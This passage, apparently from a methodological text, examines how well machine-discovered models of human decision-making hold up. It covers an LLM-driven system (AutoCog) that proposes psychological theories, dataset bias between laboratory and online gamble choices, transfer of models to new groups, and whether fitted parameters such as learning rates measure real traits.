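*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these problems with AutoCog, a system that collects new data as it searches. AutoCog uses the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose theories and design experiments. The researchers specify the task, the permitted range of experiments, a model's inputs and outputs, and two starting theories. The task is a version of the product-choice experiment in which participants are told how often each expert is right. Each theory consists of a verbal description, a short program that returns choice probabilities, and a range for each parameter.

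Each cycle has four stages:

1. For each of the two current theories, the language model designs an experiment on which that theory should do better than its rival, and a statistic that should show the difference. AutoCog simulates both theories and accepts the design if the statistic would separate them with 25 participants (p < 0.01). If no design passes after several attempts, it uses the last one.
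2. AutoCog runs both experiments online, with 25 new participants in each, who make about 96 choices.
3. It simulates each theory with parameter values drawn from the stated ranges, without fitting them to individuals, and compares the statistics with those from real participants. The language model then judges which theory is weaker.
4. The language model revises or replaces that theory. It makes up to ten attempts, and AutoCog keeps a new version only if it reduces the average discrepancy over all the experiments so far.

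Running new experiments in every cycle protects against spurious rules, since a theory that fitted the earlier experiments by luck will probably do badly on the next ones. But after each cycle, AutoCog adds the new data to the pool it uses to select revisions, so the final theories' scores on that pool are no longer scores on unseen data.

### Recovering known strategies

Jagadish and colleagues first replaced the participants with simulated ones that followed a known strategy, to see whether AutoCog would find it. They used the take-the-best heuristic from the product-choice experiment, the weighted-additive rule (WADD) with the experts' accuracies as weights, and tallying, which counts the experts in favor of each product. They left the true strategy out of the starting theories and ran AutoCog five times for each strategy, with five cycles per run.

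Jagadish and colleagues then compared each theory's implied choice rates on 24 standard problems with the true strategy's rates. The starting theories had a mean squared error of 0.066, and AutoCog's final theories had one of 0.013. The better of the two final theories in each run had an error of 0.0025, or typically 5 percentage points. The true strategy scored 0.0006 against itself because of random variation in the simulations. They call the last two figures indistinguishable (p = 0.10), but a nonsignificant difference between 15 pairs of scores doesn't show that they are equal.

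A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how similar each theory's mechanism was to the true one, giving 1 for the same rule and 0.5 for a recognizable variant. The average across all 30 final theories was 0.70, and their MSE was 0.013. The MSE of 0.0025 covers only the better theory in each run, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true mechanism. Comparing it with the 0.70 therefore doesn't show that AutoCog matched behavior almost perfectly while often getting the mechanism wrong. AutoCog always keeps two rival theories, so a run could end with an exact match and a different theory that lowers the average.

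The results with noisy choices are better evidence that a model can fit behavior well without matching the mechanism that produced it. When Jagadish and colleagues replaced half the simulated choices with coin flips, the MSE hardly changed, at 0.011, but the similarity score fell from 0.70 to 0.60. With three quarters replaced, the MSE was 0.029 and the similarity score was 0.53. The fall to 0.60 could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 0.05.

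To find out whether AutoCog depended on textbook theories, the researchers also simulated six odd strategies:

| Simulated strategy | MSE of recovered theories |
|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B | 0.003 |
| Repeat the previous response | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Follow the least reliable expert whose ratings differ | 0.065 |
| Use only the least reliable expert | 0.141 |
| Oppose the majority of the three standard strategies | 0.214 |

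AutoCog recovered the exact mechanism for each of the top four in at least two of three runs. Jagadish and colleagues say that theories for the other two become "behaviorally aligned" with the truth when the search runs for 20 cycles, but MSEs of 0.141 and 0.214 seem too high for that, because a model that always predicted 50% could never have an MSE above 0.25.

Another comparison shows that the language model's prior knowledge helps it find a famous strategy from weak data. When the researchers used random experiments instead of designed ones, AutoCog still recovered take-the-best in all three runs. It never recovered two odd strategies, repeating the last response and following the least reliable expert, which required experiments that could tell them apart. With designed experiments, it had recovered the first in all three runs and the second in two.

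The most direct test for spurious finds is to run the search on pure noise. In an example where every simulated choice was a coin flip, AutoCog returned a theory that guesses at random at least 90% of the time. The theory still contained a rule for counting favorable ratings, but the rule hardly affected its choices. This is reassuring, but a few runs cannot establish a rate of false discoveries. If a search finds nothing in three runs on pure noise, its false-discovery rate could still be as high as 63%, at a 95% confidence level.

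### AutoCog's results with people

In the first run with real participants, ratings were either good or bad, and the starting theories were take-the-best and WADD. Over five cycles and 250 participants, the best theory's MSE fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. The best final theory was the power rule, which weights each expert by accuracy^γ. It behaves like tallying when γ is near 0, like WADD when γ = 1, and like take-the-best when γ is large. The other final theory, in which people switch between take-the-best and a version of WADD, had an MSE of 0.048. On data from a 2014 study by Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen, the power rule had an MSE of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for WADD. The run did not use these data, but they come from the same study that Rmus and colleagues used in their product-choice task, and the paper was public before the language model's training data ended.

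In the second run, experts gave numerical ratings, such as 0 to 5, and AutoCog began with take-the-best and tallying. It ended with two theories that describe different mental processes. In *Diminishing Returns WADD*, a rating r has the value

u(r) = (r + s)^α − s^α

where α is between 0.1 and 1 and s between 0.1 and 5. People then weight these values by the experts' accuracies and add them up. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds 0.41, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.21. In *Satisficing WADD*, each person has a threshold and sorts every rating into satisfactory or unsatisfactory before adding up the weights. Someone with a threshold of 3 sees no difference between a 4 and a 5.

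Satisficing WADD and Diminishing Returns WADD both had an average MSE of 0.018 over the ten experiments, compared with 0.128 and 0.148 for the starting theories. The correlation between predicted and observed choice rates was slightly but not significantly higher for Satisficing WADD (0.80 against 0.77). Jagadish and colleagues still chose Diminishing Returns WADD after looking at plots of the predictions. Satisficing WADD predicted a choice rate between 45% and 55% for 54% of the problems, while Diminishing Returns WADD did so for only 20%.

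Diminishing Returns WADD makes more definite predictions than the other theory, which is a reason to find it more interesting but not evidence that it is true. MSE already penalizes a forecast of 50% when people strongly favor one product, and the two theories tied on MSE.

The tie is less surprising given that a population with different thresholds can produce a pattern like diminishing returns. Suppose that 29% of people have a threshold between 0 and 1, 22% have one between 1 and 2, and 18%, 16% and 15% have thresholds at the next three steps. The share of people who find a rating satisfactory then rises by 29 percentage points from 0 to 1 but by only 15 from 4 to 5, much like the curve with α = 0.5, even though nobody in the population has a curved scale of value.

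### The preregistered follow-up

Jagadish and colleagues then tested Diminishing Returns WADD on new participants. They preregistered the study, filing their predictions, sample sizes and analysis plan before collecting any data. Fifty people took part in an experiment testing the first hypothesis, and 100 others in one testing the second and third.

| Hypothesis | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
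| H1: choices match the theory more often than WADD | 63.2% against 36.8%, a difference of 0.264 | 0.111 to 0.417 |
| H1: more often than tallying | 67.8% against 32.2%, a difference of 0.356 | 0.230 to 0.483 |
| H1: more often than take-the-best | 63.4% against 36.6%, a difference of 0.268 | 0.131 to 0.404 |
| H2: people prefer an advantage low on the scale to an equal one high on it | 58.2% | 54.3% to 62.1% |
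| H3: an advantage has less effect when all ratings are higher | 77.4% against 74.5%, a difference of 0.029 | −0.003 to 0.061 |

For H1, participants saw only problems on which the theory and one of three rivals made opposite predictions, so the results clearly count against those rivals. But tallying and take-the-best had already done badly in the search, and the test did not include Satisficing WADD, the rival that had tied with the winner.

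H2 concerns choices such as ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2 for product A against 0, 5, 2 and 2 for product B. A leads by one point at the bottom of the scale, and B by one point at the top. If the more reliable expert favors each kind of product equally often, ordinary WADD predicts an even split. The observed 58.2% is modest but well above chance, and is good evidence that a point counts for more at the bottom of the scale across the population. But it doesn't show that any individual has a curved scale. In the invented population of people with thresholds, 29% would see only A's advantage, 15% would see only B's, and the rest would guess, so 57% would choose A, which is well inside the 95% interval.

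The evidence for H3 is weak. For example, the test compares ratings of 2, 0, 1 and 1 with 0, 2, 1 and 1, then adds 3 to every rating. The difference in choice rates was 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. It is significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Jagadish and colleagues had preregistered the one-tailed test, so they didn't choose it to make the result significant, but the data are still compatible with no effect.

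The effect is also smaller than strong curvature would imply. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, the two-point advantage is worth 0.73 at the low end and 0.45 at the high end. If 77.4% of people chose the target product at the low end, the softmax rule would predict about 68% at the high end (ignoring random lapses and differences between people), a fall of 9 points. A gentler curve would fit the smaller observed fall, and at α = 1 the theory becomes ordinary WADD. H3 therefore tested only the direction of the effect, and thresholds that are more common at the low end would produce an effect in the same direction.

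A better test would present each participant with one-point differences at every level of the scale. Someone with diminishing returns should respond to all of them, but less strongly toward the top. Someone with a threshold should respond strongly to one difference and guess on the others. Averaging over participants would hide this contrast, so researchers would have to analyze each person separately.

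### How new is the finding?

Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity to ratings a previously unreported regularity and "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide." They point out that none of the three standard heuristics predicts it, but acknowledge that it resembles an idea in prospect theory, that each further gain of the same size adds less value.

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, is even closer. In its additive form, an option's value is Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, uᵢ converts that level into utility, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. Diminishing Returns WADD is the special case in which every uᵢ is the same curve and the weights are the experts' stated accuracies. Jagadish and colleagues note that participants in their task are told the accuracies, whereas the older theory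 uses each person's own weights. The result adds at most evidence that people apply a familiar kind of curve to expert ratings, so it is poor evidence that AutoCog can go beyond the theories in its language model's training data.

Decades of research on gambles had already made diminishing sensitivity plausible, so this rule is less likely to have fit the data by chance than one that nobody had reason to expect.

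### Safeguards in order of strength

Testing a rule on new choices is a stronger safeguard than correcting its score on old ones, because a correction depends on knowing everything the search tried. The strongest such tests use situations in which the remaining rival rules predict different choices.

| Safeguard, strongest first | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A preregistered experiment that separates the model from every rival that fits equally well | Luck, reuse of data, and the rivals tested | Rivals that nobody thought of, and other people and tasks |
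| New choices of the same kind, collected after the search ends | Luck, reuse of data, and a language model's knowledge of published results | Rivals that predict the same choices |
| An untouched part of the original dataset, used once | Luck and reuse of data | Quirks of the whole dataset, and results the language model has read |
| Repeating the whole search on simulated noise and known rules | A search that often invents rules or misses them | Whether this particular rule is real |
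| A reality check on the recorded scores | Luck among the recorded models | Unrecorded models, and proposals that depended on earlier scores |
| A penalty for parameters and for the choice of form | Complicated models that fit noise | Forms that nobody can count |

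## Does the model hold for other people, tasks and settings?

The preregistered follow-up to AutoCog's search tested the discovered rule on new participants, but with the same task. *Transfer* is a model's accuracy on people, tasks or settings that differ in kind from those used to discover the model. The meaning of a failure depends on whether the test changed the people, the task or the setting.

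| What is new | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Gambles held out from the same dataset | The model overfitted the gambles it was trained on |
| People | The same gambles in another country | The parameter values, or the rule itself, belong to one population |
| Dataset | Laboratory choices instead of online ones | The model absorbed something about how researchers collected the data |
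| Kind of task | Stating a price for a gamble instead of choosing between two | The rule describes responses to one task, not a general way of valuing gambles |
| Conditions | Much larger prizes, or no feedback on outcomes | The model leaves out something that influences the choices |

These tests are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, but they overlap, because a new dataset usually includes new people and new items. Testing under changed conditions comes closest to Woodward's idea of explanation, because the model has to predict the result of an intervention.

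Peterson and colleagues used held-out gambles from choices13k and a test set from Prolific, a second online platform, but the Prolific set still differs only slightly from the original data.

### From the laboratory to the internet

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether models of online choices also predict choices in a laboratory, and vice versa. Their laboratory data came from two prediction contests, CPC15 and CPC18, in which students at two Israeli universities chose between gambles much like those in choices13k. CPC15 has only 150 problems, too few to train a neural network from scratch, so the researchers first trained one on simulated choices from BEAST, the handwritten model that did well in the 2015 contest, and then trained it further on CPC15.

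The table gives each model's MSE on test problems. The last model is the unconstrained network that Peterson and colleagues had used as their most flexible class.

| Model | Trained on | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0098 | 0.0076 | 0.0253 |
| Network with BEAST pretraining | CPC15 | 0.0053 | 0.0064 | 0.0277 |
| Network with BEAST pretraining | choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0156 | 0.0100 |
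| Same network without pretraining | choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0238 | 0.0130 |
| Unconstrained network | choices13k | 0.0201 | 0.0224 | 0.0133 |

The network trained on CPC15 did almost as well on CPC18, which had new students and new gambles but the same universities and procedure. On choices13k, its typical error rose from 7 percentage points to 17. The networks trained on choices13k were also much less accurate on laboratory data, although they had learned from nearly a hundred times as many problems.

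Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the network trained on choices13k without pretraining had nearly the same MSE on its training problems (0.0125) as on the test problems (0.0130). Thomas and colleagues diagnose *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between datasets that supposedly sample the same behavior. Held-out data cannot reveal this bias because they come from the same source as the training data. BEAST had the same trouble on choices13k, so the problem is not limited to machine-discovered models.

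But the increase from 0.0053 to 0.0277 exaggerates the loss. In CPC15, 446 students each faced 30 of the 150 problems, so each choice rate is an average over about 89 people. In choices13k, each is an average over about 16 people, and sampling error alone can add roughly 0.01 to the MSE. A fairer comparison for 0.0277 is the 0.0100 that a similar network achieved after training on choices13k. The laboratory network's root-mean-square error online was about 1.7 times the best online error in the table. The online network's error in the laboratory was 1.6 times the best laboratory error (MSEs of 0.0138 and 0.0053), so transfer was about equally poor in both directions.

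### Dominated gambles and decision noise

The two datasets have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues could not simply compare people's answers to the same problems. Instead, they used two networks, one trained on each dataset, to predict choices for every problem in choices13k, and then looked for features of the gambles that explained the differences between the predictions. In a linear regression, the raw payoffs, probabilities and other basic descriptors accounted for only 12% of the variation in these differences. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding concepts from psychology raised it to 58%.

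One of the most informative concepts was stochastic dominance. Gamble A stochastically dominates gamble B if A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for at least one amount. Suppose A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, while B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A has a 95% chance of paying at least $14, compared with 90% for B, and a 90% chance of paying $96, compared with 85% for B. The two gambles are equally likely to pay at least $12 and at least $90. Someone who prefers more money therefore has no reason to choose B.

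In nearly all CPC15 problems with a dominant gamble, the share choosing it was between 84% and 100%. In choices13k, the share ranged from 62% to 97%. Wherever one gamble was clearly better, the online choices in choices13k were closer to an even split than those in CPC15.

The researchers also tried to find these concepts automatically with SHAP, a popular method that divides a network's output among its inputs. Applied to the difference between the two networks, SHAP gave the most weight to the payoffs and probabilities. Thomas and colleagues then used the SHAP values to linearly predict the more useful concepts, and the values accounted for 14% to 54% of the variation in the psychological ones. Dominance is a relation among all the payoffs and probabilities, so a list of how much each one mattered does not reveal it. Researchers recognized its importance because decades of work on choice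 had given them the concept. Another automated method might still find dominance.

Since online choices were less extreme, Thomas and colleagues suspected that they were noisier. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's prediction p:

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] = f × ln[p / (1 − p)]

final prediction = (1 − g) × p₁ + g × 0.5

The factor f shrinks the log odds, which moves every prediction toward 50%. The parameter g is the share of participants who guess. The best estimates were f = 0.624 and g = 0.276.

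Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble. The log odds are ln 19, or 2.94. Multiplying by 0.624 gives 1.84, which corresponds to 86%. If 27.6% of participants guess, the final prediction is 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50%, or about 76%. A laboratory prediction of 60% falls only to 55%, so the correction mostly affects problems on which nearly all students agreed.

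These two parameters lowered the laboratory network's MSE from 0.0269 to 0.0149 on the choices13k training problems and from 0.0277 to 0.0153 on the test problems. The reduction on the test problems closes 70% of the gap to the similar network trained on choices13k. This is a large improvement for two parameters, but the researchers estimated both from choices13k, so it was not a blind forecast of online behavior. The same correction raised the MSE on CPC15 from 0.0053 to 0.0143, which is expected if the extra noise is specific to the online data.

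The result supports describing the difference as noise, but it is weaker evidence about where the noise comes from. The data contain only choice rates, and a rate of 76% could arise because a quarter of people guess or because everyone is somewhat inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory is always the better setting. They cite a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used for choices13k, did better on an attention check than laboratory participants did on a similar one.

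### What this means for the mixture of theories

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the 2021 study is hard to read as the automatic discovery of a general theory of risky choice. But they did not test the mixture of theories itself, and they leave open whether models with more theory built in would transfer better.

The mixture's fixed probability for dominated gambles is the part least likely to generalize. The model learned this probability from choices13k, where 16% of the problems involve dominance. A value that fits the online choices will almost certainly be too high for the laboratory ones.

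The utility functions, weighting functions and selectors may generalize better. If online participants value gambles as students do but choose more noisily, a model of the valuation could still be right. But if a model has no separate term for guessing, fitting it to data from people who guess could distort its other parts. To check, researchers could keep the functions and selectors fixed and re-estimate only the noise and the probability for dominated gambles on CPC15. If the mixture then predicted about as well as a version trained entirely on laboratory data, its account of valuation would have transferred. If it did not, some of the context effects it found might be specific to the online setting.

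### New people or new gambles?

CPC15 and choices13k differ in their participants, gambles, pay and procedure, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes a model's predictions less accurate. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new people from that of new gambles. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. As in the Zurich data, participants had stated what gambles with two possible outcomes were worth to them. They fitted each model to one group and used it unchanged to predict another group's answers, repeating this for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups.

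Some groups are harder to predict than others because their members disagree more. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's error by the best available one:

normalized transfer error = error on the new group after fitting to the old one / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group

A value of 1 means using the old group's data adds no error, and a value of 2 means the error is twice as large as it could have been. Errors are square roots of the MSE, so they are in dollars. A related measure, *transfer deterioration*, divides by the same model's error after refitting to the new group, so it shows how much that model would gain from new data.

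The comparison included expected utility theory, prospect theory and two general-purpose methods, one of them a random forest (an average of many decision trees). When training and test data came from the same group, the general-purpose methods predicted better in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's.

The order reversed across groups, where prospect theory predicted more reliably than the random forest. In a 2023 draft, Andrews and colleagues report that the middle 90% of normalized transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models lost almost no accuracy in their best cases, but the random forest's errors were much larger in its worst cases.

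Andrews and colleagues tested the explanation that the random forest is more flexible and learns quirks of one group. They used 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had answered questions about the same 28 gambles. If the random forest had learned quirks of one population, it should have done badly in the others, but the methods' ranges of transfer error were nearly indistinguishable. Another reason to doubt the explanation is that prospect theory is also flexible on gambles with two outcomes, where it can fit even random data fairly well.

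The researchers then pooled the countries and split the data by gamble, so that a model learned from answers about one gamble and predicted answers about another. Prospect theory and expected utility theory outperformed the general-purpose methods by a large margin, wider than in the original comparison. The general-purpose methods' difficulty therefore came far more from new gambles than from new people.

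A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this with a utility function of about x^0.58, while a decision tree can fit it by always predicting $3. If people elsewhere value the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose the gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and that people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3.

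The real data show a similar pattern. Three of the 44 groups saw gambles with the same two prizes throughout, so only the probabilities varied. A simple rule predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's when the training data came from one of these groups, and 1.43 times otherwise.

These results do not show that handwritten theories always transfer better than discovered ones. Andrews and colleagues used standard versions of both general-purpose methods and mostly trained them on a single group. The gap was smaller when they trained on three. They also did not test a model like the mixture. The mixture's utility and weighting functions relate one gamble to another much as prospect theory does, but the training of its selector networks does not ensure sensible outputs for prizes of $10,000.

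### Combining theory with machine learning

Researchers can also give a machine-learning method a theory to work with. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of CPC18, a contest to predict choices in 60 problems whose results the organizers had not yet published. Peterson, Bourgin, Reichman and Griffiths, who also worked on the mixture of theories, were on the winning team. Their entry used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. Its inputs included 13 features based on the psychological mechanisms in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction.

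The organizers measured a model's accuracy by how many people they would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioral theory, and it came 16th with 15.2. With only 210 problems to learn from, behavioral theory improved predictions more than a sophisticated algorithm did.

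The choice of theory also mattered. In a separate analysis of 48 new problems without feedback, BEAST had an MSE of 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for the better of two versions of prospect theory. BEAST was more accurate here even though its main assumptions concern how people respond to feedback, while the researchers had fitted prospect theory to choices without feedback.

The winning model, later named BEAST-GB, is relevant to the criticism by Thomas and colleagues, although the contest was confined to the laboratory. In a later abstract, Plonsky and colleagues report that the model outperforms deep learning models on large datasets and generalizes well across experimental contexts. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), recommends building on behavioral theory even when data are plentiful and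 "even when the theory alone falters."

BEAST did falter on choices13k, but under the noise model its predictions could still be useful there. Shrinking every prediction toward 50% changes the predicted rates but not their order, so if students favor gamble B more strongly on one problem than on another, online workers should too. A tree-based method can learn the new rates from data as long as the theory puts the problems in roughly the right order. Similarly, Plonsky and colleagues noted in 2019 that such a method would do equally well if BEAST's predictions were reversed.

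They also proposed using BEAST's mechanisms to explain the winner's predictions, since the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.963. But models with different mechanisms can predict about equally well (the Rashomon effect), so the correlation justifies applying BEAST's explanation to the winner only to the extent that there is independent evidence for BEAST.

Theory was less helpful when the task changed more. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examines choices between options described in words instead of numbers, such as one offering consistency without any surprisingly high rewards and another offering a chance of a larger gain. The researchers tried several ways of using BEAST, including pretraining on 20,000 numerical problems labeled with its predictions, but models with no behavioral theory predicted better. BEAST calculates with payoffs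 and probabilities, which such descriptions do not give, so this result is more a limit on BEAST's scope than evidence against its account of numerical gambles.

### Does transfer show that a model explains?

A model can pass some transfer tests without explaining anything. In the 30-country data, a table of the average answer for each of the 28 gambles would probably predict a new country about as well as prospect theory did, because the questions would be the same. Craver's barometer would likewise forecast the weather in many countries without explaining it.

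Broader training data make it easier to pass in this way. If a predictor were trained on laboratory and online choices, small and large prizes, and people from dozens of countries, most new tests would resemble something in its training data. Centaur had this advantage when it predicted choices in tasks with new cover stories. Success is better evidence of an explanation when the test lies well outside the training data and rival models predict a different result. If a model fitted to prizes below $100 correctly predicts choices about $10,000, it has probably captured something about how choices depend on money, though this wouldn't show which mental steps produce the choices.

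Conversely, a correct explanation can fail a transfer test if its parameter values change. In the choice between a sure 50 and a 60% chance of 100, the expected-payoff model with η = 0.1 predicted that 73% of people would gamble. If people elsewhere value money the same way but choose less consistently, with η = 0.05, only 62% will gamble. The original model would be wrong by 11 points even though its account of how people value the options was right. Researchers should therefore report results both with every parameter unchanged and with a few re-estimated, and should say in advance which parameters they expect to change and why.

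Testing a model under changed conditions can make such expectations precise. Economists have long used models to forecast the effects of untried policies, as Daniel McFadden did in 1974 for demand on the new BART rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. Andrews and colleagues caution that their guarantees for new groups do not automatically cover such forecasts, because conditions before and after a policy change differ systematically. They also cite a 2019 study by Michael Gechter and colleagues, in which structural economic models gave better recommendations for cash-transfer programs in new settings than general-purpose methods did.

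The noise model allows a similar test on a small scale. If 27.6% of online participants guess because they are not paying attention, then higher pay or stricter attention checks should reduce the estimated share of guessers, g, and bring choices between dominated gambles closer to the laboratory results. The effect of a larger prize on how people value a gamble should stay roughly the same. If better attention also changed those valuations, or did not change g, then g would be a useful correction to the predictions but not a measure of how many people guess.

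## When does a fitted parameter stand for something in the person?

A parameter can improve a model's forecasts without measuring what its name suggests, as may be true of the share of guessers, g. Psychologists often take the names of parameters literally, for example when they compare the learning rates of children and adults or use a parameter as a marker of a psychiatric condition. Four tests bear on whether they are right to do so:

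- *Identifiability*: different parameter values predict different data.
- *Parameter recovery*: when researchers simulate data with known parameter values, fitting returns those values.
- *Stability*: a person's values are similar on another day and in another task.
- *Selective influence*: a manipulation aimed at one process changes the parameter for that process and no other.

### Curvature or randomness?

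The choice between a sure 50 and a 60% chance of 100 shows how identifiability can fail. Suppose that a payoff x has utility x^ρ, so that utility equals the payoff when ρ = 1, and each extra unit adds less when ρ is lower. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.1, the softmax rule predicts that 73% of people will gamble. With ρ = 0.9, the gamble has a utility of 37.9 and the sure option 33.8, so the difference shrinks from 10 to about 4. But if η also rises to 0.247, the model still predicts 73%. For any ρ above about 0.74, some value of η gives the same prediction, so no number of choices on this problem could determine ρ.

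A second problem, 20 for sure against a 25% chance of 100, helps to separate the possibilities:

| ρ | η | Share gambling, first problem | Share gambling, second problem | Choices needed to rule it out if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 73% | 65% | about 900 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 73% | 62% | – |
| 0.9 | 0.247 | 73% | 56% | about 230 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 73% | 27% | under 10 |

The last column shows how many choices on the second problem are needed for the difference from 62% to equal two standard errors, assuming the first rate is known exactly. The two problems can rule out strong curvature with few choices, but they hardly distinguish face value from a utility function that curves slightly upward. Whether a parameter can be identified therefore depends on the problems as well as the model.

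The table also shows why η is hard to interpret by itself. Someone with η = 0.247 and someone with η = 0.1 choose the gamble equally often in the first problem, because the larger η makes up for smaller utilities. The larger η therefore doesn't show that the person with η = 0.247 is more consistent.

Other kinds of data can help identify parameters. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* (Ballard and McClure, 2019) showed that, in learning models, fitting response times together with choices can make parameters easier to identify.

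### Parameter recovery

To test recovery, a researcher picks values such as ρ = 1 and η = 0.1, simulates as many choices as a real participant would make, and fits the model to them. She repeats this for many values and compares the estimates with the values she picked. If the simulated participants faced only the first problem, the fit could return ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.247 just as easily as the true values. The test also shows when an experiment is too short to recover the parameters, even if they are identifiable in principle.

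Good parameter recovery shows only that the researcher could measure the parameter if real people followed the model. It does not show that people have the parameter, because the simulated people follow the model by design.

Much of the research on these questions uses reinforcement-learning models, in which a person keeps an estimate Q of how rewarding each option is and updates it after each outcome:

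new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the reward is 1, the new Q is 0.6. The softmax rule turns the Q values into choice probabilities. α and η are often hard to estimate separately, because a slow learner who chooses consistently can look much like a fast learner who chooses more randomly.

One parameter may also be easier to recover than another in the same model. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes a test with 30 simulated learners. A neural network estimated η more accurately than two other methods, but its advantage in estimating α was not statistically significant.

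Even the fitting procedure can affect a parameter's estimated value. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* compared two ways of fitting learning models to ten datasets of choices by people and animals: Nelder–Mead, the usual search algorithm in this field, and a method based on neural networks and modern optimization. The two methods predicted choices about equally well but gave different parameter estimates. This can happen when many combinations of values fit almost equally well, as in the first gambling problem, because the estimate then depends on where the algorithm stops.

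The neural-network estimates were also more consistent when the same people were measured again, and closer to the true values in simulations with little data. The second result matters more, because a method can be consistently wrong. A researcher comparing only predictive accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either set.

### Does a person have one learning rate?

If a learning rate is a lasting trait, people who learn quickly in one task should also learn quickly in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, and analyzed the 247 who met the criteria for all three of these tasks:

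- In the butterfly task, participants guessed which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. Correct guesses paid off 70% of the time and incorrect ones 30%.
- In the box task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes switched roles without warning.
- In the key task, participants learned which of three keys to press for each picture, in blocks of two to five pictures. Every correct press earned a point, and no incorrect one did.

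The researchers compared many models for each task and kept the best. The average learning rate after rewards was 0.07 in the key task, 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.77 in the box task. Parameter values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task, so it makes no sense to say that a participant "has a learning rate of 0.2."

People might still keep their rank across tasks, so that the fastest learners in one task are also the fastest in the others. To check, the researchers predicted each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. On standardized scales, a coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

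| Parameter | Butterfly and box | Butterfly and key | Box and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice randomness | 0.28* | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after rewards | 0.13* | 0.23* | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after non-rewards | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

(An asterisk marks p < 0.05, and a dash means that at least one of the two models had no such free parameter.)

Even the largest coefficient, 0.28, corresponds to only about 8% of the variation between people. No parameter generalized between the box and key tasks, which had the least in common. The learning rate after non-rewards was lowest at ages of around 13 to 15 in the box task, but rose into early adulthood in the key task.

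To check whether poor parameter recovery could explain these weak relationships, Eckstein and colleagues simulated learners who had the same parameter values in every task, and fitted them in the same way. All the shared parameters predicted each other across tasks in the simulated data, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks, the correlations were significantly lower among real people than among the simulated learners. Estimation noise therefore can't account for all of the instability. But the simulated learners followed the fitted models exactly, so the test does not rule out that the models leave out something real people do.

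There is evidence that a fitted parameter can reflect processes the model leaves out. A person's learning rate in the butterfly task could be partly predicted from their working-memory capacity in the key task, where the model had separate parameters for memory. Someone who remembers which flower was rewarded last time will look like a fast learner if the model doesn't include memory. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 participants and found that a fast memory process combined with a slower habit-like one explained their learning best. Neither process worked like standard reinforcement learning, so a learning rate fitted to such data would measure a mixture of the two.

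A parameter that changes between tasks could still stand for something in the person, if people adjust it. In the key task, a missed reward always meant the response was wrong, so it made sense to learn from it quickly. In the box task, even the right box was empty a quarter of the time. The changes would support a theory that predicted each person's learning rate from such features. Eckstein and colleagues suggest adaptation as a possible explanation, but note that it does not fit everything they found, such as the different ages at which learning rates were closest to optimal.

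### Selective influence

Selective influence is the most demanding of the four tests because it requires an experiment that changes one process at a time. If η measures how randomly people choose, then time pressure should lower η without changing ρ. If ρ measures how people value money, then an intervention that affects only this valuation should change ρ but not η. Either parameter could fail the test even if the model predicts choices well in every condition.

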